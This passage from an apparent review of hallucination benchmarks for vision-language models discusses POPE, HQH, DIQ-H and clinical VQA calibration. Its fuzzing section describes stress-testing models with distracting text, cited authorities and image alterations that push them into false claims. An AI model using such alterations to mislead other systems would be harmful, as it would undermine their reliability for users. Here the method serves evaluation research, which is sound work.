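MiniGPT-4 scored higher than LLaVA on POPE but lower on question answering. Li and colleagues suggest this is because MiniGPT-4 was trained to follow instructions using only captions, while LLaVA's training included complex questions. They conclude that a model that hallucinates less is not always better at answering questions.

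Another explanation is that LLaVA was biased towards answering "yes", so its POPE scores were almost no measure of what it could see. The question-answering test could measure more of its ability because it didn't reward a constant "yes" in the same way. InstructBLIP came first on every test, but it had been trained on A-OKVQA.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, borrowed methods from psychological testing to compare hallucination benchmarks themselves. They ran 20 versions of nine open models on each benchmark and calculated three correlations:

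- between two runs with different random seeds
- between the original questions and a reworded version
- between the automatic scores and people's judgements of the same answers.

A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Type of question | Repeated run | Reworded | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
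| POPE | Yes/no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER | Yes/no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER | Caption | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | Caption | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal | Open | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | Open | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| HQH | Open | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

POPE's scores are almost perfectly repeatable, but they changed a lot when the questions were negated, which reversed the correct answers. Qwen-VL-7B answered "yes" to 32.5% of the original questions, so it should have answered "yes" to about 67.5% of the negated ones if its answers had been consistent. It answered "yes" to only 2.1% of them, and its accuracy fell from 79.1% to 50.0%.

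Yan and colleagues attribute such results to a bias towards "yes" or "no". Trouble with negation could also explain them. A question such as "Is there no cat in the image?" is awkward even for people, because "no" can mean either that there is a cat or that there isn't. The open questions got a milder test, since the researchers only reworded them with synonyms. The gap between 0.36 and 0.91 therefore exaggerates how much more stable open questions are.

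Caption scores depended on the wording of the prompt. One version of InstructBLIP wrote 105 words on average when given "Describe the image." and 10 words when given "Provide a description of the image." Its rate of invented objects on AMBER fell from 15.1% with the first prompt to 3.7% with the second. Otter wrote longer captions with the second prompt, and its rate rose from 10.2% to 12.8%.

For the last column, people judged the answers that models gave to each benchmark's own questions. POPE's 0.96 therefore shows that its scoring program usually marks those answers correctly, but it is not evidence that POPE predicts hallucination in other tasks. A separate check of the items found 84% of a POPE sample valid, close to the share that Neuhaus and Hein confirmed when they relabelled it.

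Yan and colleagues built HQH, the benchmark in the last row, to avoid the weaknesses they had found, so another team needs to confirm its good results in their own tests. It has 4,000 open-ended questions about images from Visual Genome. A language model judges whether the main answer is right and then counts any further claims that contradict the image.

Counting the extra claims reverses the ranking of GLM-4V-9B and GPT-4o. GLM-4V-9B gave a wrong main answer to 32.1% of the questions and GPT-4o to 33.0%, so a test that scores only the main answer would put GLM-4V-9B slightly ahead. But GLM-4V-9B added 0.44 false claims per answer and GPT-4o 0.22, so 42.2% of GLM-4V-9B's answers contained some hallucination, compared with 37.0% of GPT-4o's. However, GPT-4o also judged the answers and may have favoured its own.

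### When scores stop separating models

A benchmark saturates when most models score near its ceiling, which makes them hard to tell apart. POPE is close to this point. Chen and Yang's team measured an F1 of 85.9 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 88.9 for the much newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Wrong labels can keep the ceiling well below 100, so a small gap in scores may hide a larger gap in ability.

Models can score near the maximum because they have improved or because their training covered the test. Mickus and colleagues point out that tests made from models' own outputs also become less useful for diagnosis as newer models replace the ones that produced those outputs.

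*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* tries to keep a test difficult by altering its items. The name comes from software fuzzing, which feeds a program many altered inputs to find failures. The paper starts with 2,170 items, of which 900 are yes/no questions and the rest are open. The items cover objects, knowledge and instructions, and one tests whether a model will refuse to name the last digit of pi.

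Text alterations add irrelevant sentences, complicate the grammar, mention an object and then say it is absent, or cite a supposed authority. Image alterations add stickers or logos around the picture, change its style, or supply several pictures and instruct the model to use only one. The altered question is meant to keep its original answer.

A program searches for the combinations that cause the most hallucination:

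1. It sorts the items by type of hallucination and question format, and sets aside 20% of each group for the search.
2. For each group it creates 1,024 recipes, each with up to five text and five image alterations at different strengths.
3. It tries each recipe on four items, then runs 16 more trials, favouring recipes that have worked well or have had few trials.
4. It tests the best three on all the search items and keeps the one that causes the most hallucination.

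The small trials make this search noisy. If a model hallucinates on 30% of items and the alterations have no effect, it has a 0.8% chance of failing all four items in a recipe's trial. About eight of the 1,024 recipes would therefore appear to cause failure every time, purely by chance. Testing the best three on more items helps, but a longer search might well find harder combinations.

Hallucination rates rose from 29.8% to 36.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 28.2% to 34.2% for GPT-5.2. With 2,170 items, each rate has a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points, so the increases are unlikely to be due to chance. In one example, Gemini 3 Flash correctly reported that an ordinary picture contained no car, but reported a car after the program changed the picture's style and added distracting text.

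The size of the increase is less certain. The paper's comparison with human judgements implies that people agreed with only about 55% of the hallucinations its main measure flagged, so a search that maximises this measure may partly find ways to cause false alarms. The alterations also made the average prompt about 17 times as long, and according to the paper, longer prompts tend to produce longer answers, which have more room for mistakes.

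If the search adapts to each model, two models may also get different alterations. A fair comparison tests every model on the same altered items, including some that the search never used. As with DASH-B, the resulting rates don't show how often users will see a hallucination.

A test can also saturate because it is too hard. Several models in the study hallucinated on every question they should have refused, even when the questions were unaltered. Harder versions of those questions can't show any difference between these models, but easier ones might.

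### Errors that outlast a bad picture

A camera on a robot or car may produce a few blurred frames and then recover. *DIQ-H* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's answers recover too. It has more than 500 video sequences with effects such as motion blur, sensor noise and heavy compression. In some, the early frames are degraded and the later ones are clean, and the model answers questions throughout. If the model mistakes a red car for a blue truck in a blurred frame, the test records whether it still reports a blue truck once the picture is clear.

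The main measures are:

- Hallucination rate = answers without factual support / all answers
- Recovery rate = early mistakes that the model has corrected by its final answer / all early mistakes

| Model | Hallucination rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.7% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3-90B | 19.8% | 63.7% |
| LLaVA-7B | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 31.4% | 38.9% |

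LLaVA-7B's hallucination rate was 16.9% when all frames were clean, so degradation added more than ten percentage points. The best of the 16 models left about one in five early mistakes uncorrected and Phi-3-Vision left three in five, a problem that a test with separate photographs can't detect.

The recovery rate doesn't prove that the bad frames caused the lasting errors, because some questions may be difficult even with a clear picture. Asking the same questions with only the clean frames would show how many errors remain without earlier degradation. The model's earlier answers may also contribute to these errors, since it answers in a continuing conversation and may stay consistent with what it wrote.

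Small differences between models are hard to rely on because the severity of the degradation depends on each model's earlier performance, so the models may not have been tested on equally bad pictures. Many of the recorded answers also come from a small model, Qwen-VL-7B, with a filter that removes uncertain ones. The tested models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may recover better.

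### From everyday pictures to medical images

Medical images test whether models' confidence remains useful in a field they know less about. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of measuring uncertainty on 12 models, using 1,680 multiple-choice questions. There were 210 questions for each of eight image types, such as X-rays, MRI scans and microscope slides. Two of the models had medical training, and the only commercial one was GPT-4.1 mini.

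The models answered only 34–47% of the questions correctly. The probability of the chosen option's letter was among the best measures for separating correct from incorrect answers in 11 of the 12 models, but its AUROC reached only 0.72 for the best one, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. That model was 69.3% accurate on MRI scans, where its uncertainty scores worked best. It was right about a third of the time on endoscopy images and tissue slides, where every measure had an AUROC of around 0.60 or lower. Uncertainty scores were therefore least informative where a warning of error would have been most useful. This pattern was common but not universal, and it reversed for one combination of model and measure.

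Fazla and colleagues then replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 points, but uncertainty hardly changed. For GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy fell by 12.3 points, and ECE, calculated from the letter's probability, rose by almost the same amount (12.0).

The uncertainty scores did help predict which correct answers would become wrong when the question was altered. For the questions a model had originally answered correctly, the researchers checked whether its original uncertainty was higher on those it later got wrong in altered form. The table gives the AUROC for this prediction, again using the letter's probability.

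| | "None" added, correct option kept | "None" replaces the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Adding an extra answer option lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy by only 6.8 points, but the model changed from right to wrong on 25% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, or about 12% of all questions. Changes from wrong to right offset some of this loss, so overall accuracy understates the instability. A tester could use high uncertainty to select answers for a second check, but an AUROC of 0.65 is too low to rely on for a single patient. The questions are also multiple-choice, and clinicians did not check the selected items for this study.

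*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* tested eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on three sets of questions, mainly about radiology images. The confidence figures here measure agreement among 20 repeated answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 0.307 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 0.340 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 0.204 |
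| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 0.213 |

All eight models were overconfident. Asking them to reason first, warning them of a penalty for mistakes and other changes to the prompt didn't reliably help. A simple correction called Platt scaling did. It uses questions with known answers to fit two numbers, a and d, that convert the original confidence c into a new one:

New confidence = σ(a × c + d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

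Platt scaling reduced the ECE of stated confidence, averaged over the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from 0.243 to 0.038 on yes/no and other closed questions, and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. The remaining error was about 0.10 for both when measured with bins that held equal numbers of answers, so the correction was good but less complete than it appears from ECE.

Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve AUROC. To change the order, the researchers added a hallucination score, h, that compares ten answers to the original image with ten answers to a slightly altered copy. The formula becomes σ(a × c + b × h + d), where c is the original confidence and b is normally negative. Suppose a is 3, b is −2 and d is −1. An answer with an original confidence of 0.95 gets a new confidence of 0.81 if h is 0.2, but only 0.46 if h is 1.0.

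This raised AUROC by 5.3 points on average on a 100-point scale, and by 10.1 points for stated confidence on open questions, where InternVL3-8B's AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.74. Results on closed questions were mixed, and adding the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" worked better there. Between 10 and 25 labelled examples gave most of the benefit, and the gains levelled off at 100 to 200. The main drawback is that the method needs 20 extra answers per question.

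Platt scaling worked fairly well when the researchers fitted it on one of the three datasets and used it on another, but these datasets are similar. The study by Fazla and colleagues suggests that it could fail when the correct option is missing. If the model's original confidence stays the same after that option is removed, the corrected confidence does too, no matter how many more answers are wrong. A hospital would therefore need labelled examples of its own images and questions, including some with no right option, and would need to check the calibration again when the images or questions changed.

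### A checklist for reading a score

1. Find the exact version of the items, such as POPE or its corrected version, RePOPE.
2. Look for the share of "yes" answers on a yes/no test, or the share of abstentions on a test that allows them. For abstentions, also look for the rate of needless refusals.
3. Read the full prompt and check whether it sets a length, forces a guess or tells the model to be cautious. The scoring program should be public too.
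4. Check how the tester obtained each confidence figure, what happened to missing ones, and whether the tester recalibrated them on similar questions.
5. Look for a 95% interval. At 90% accuracy, the margin is about 2.6 points with 500 independent questions.
6. Find out who built the test, which models helped to write, filter or judge it, and whether any of them appear in the ranking.
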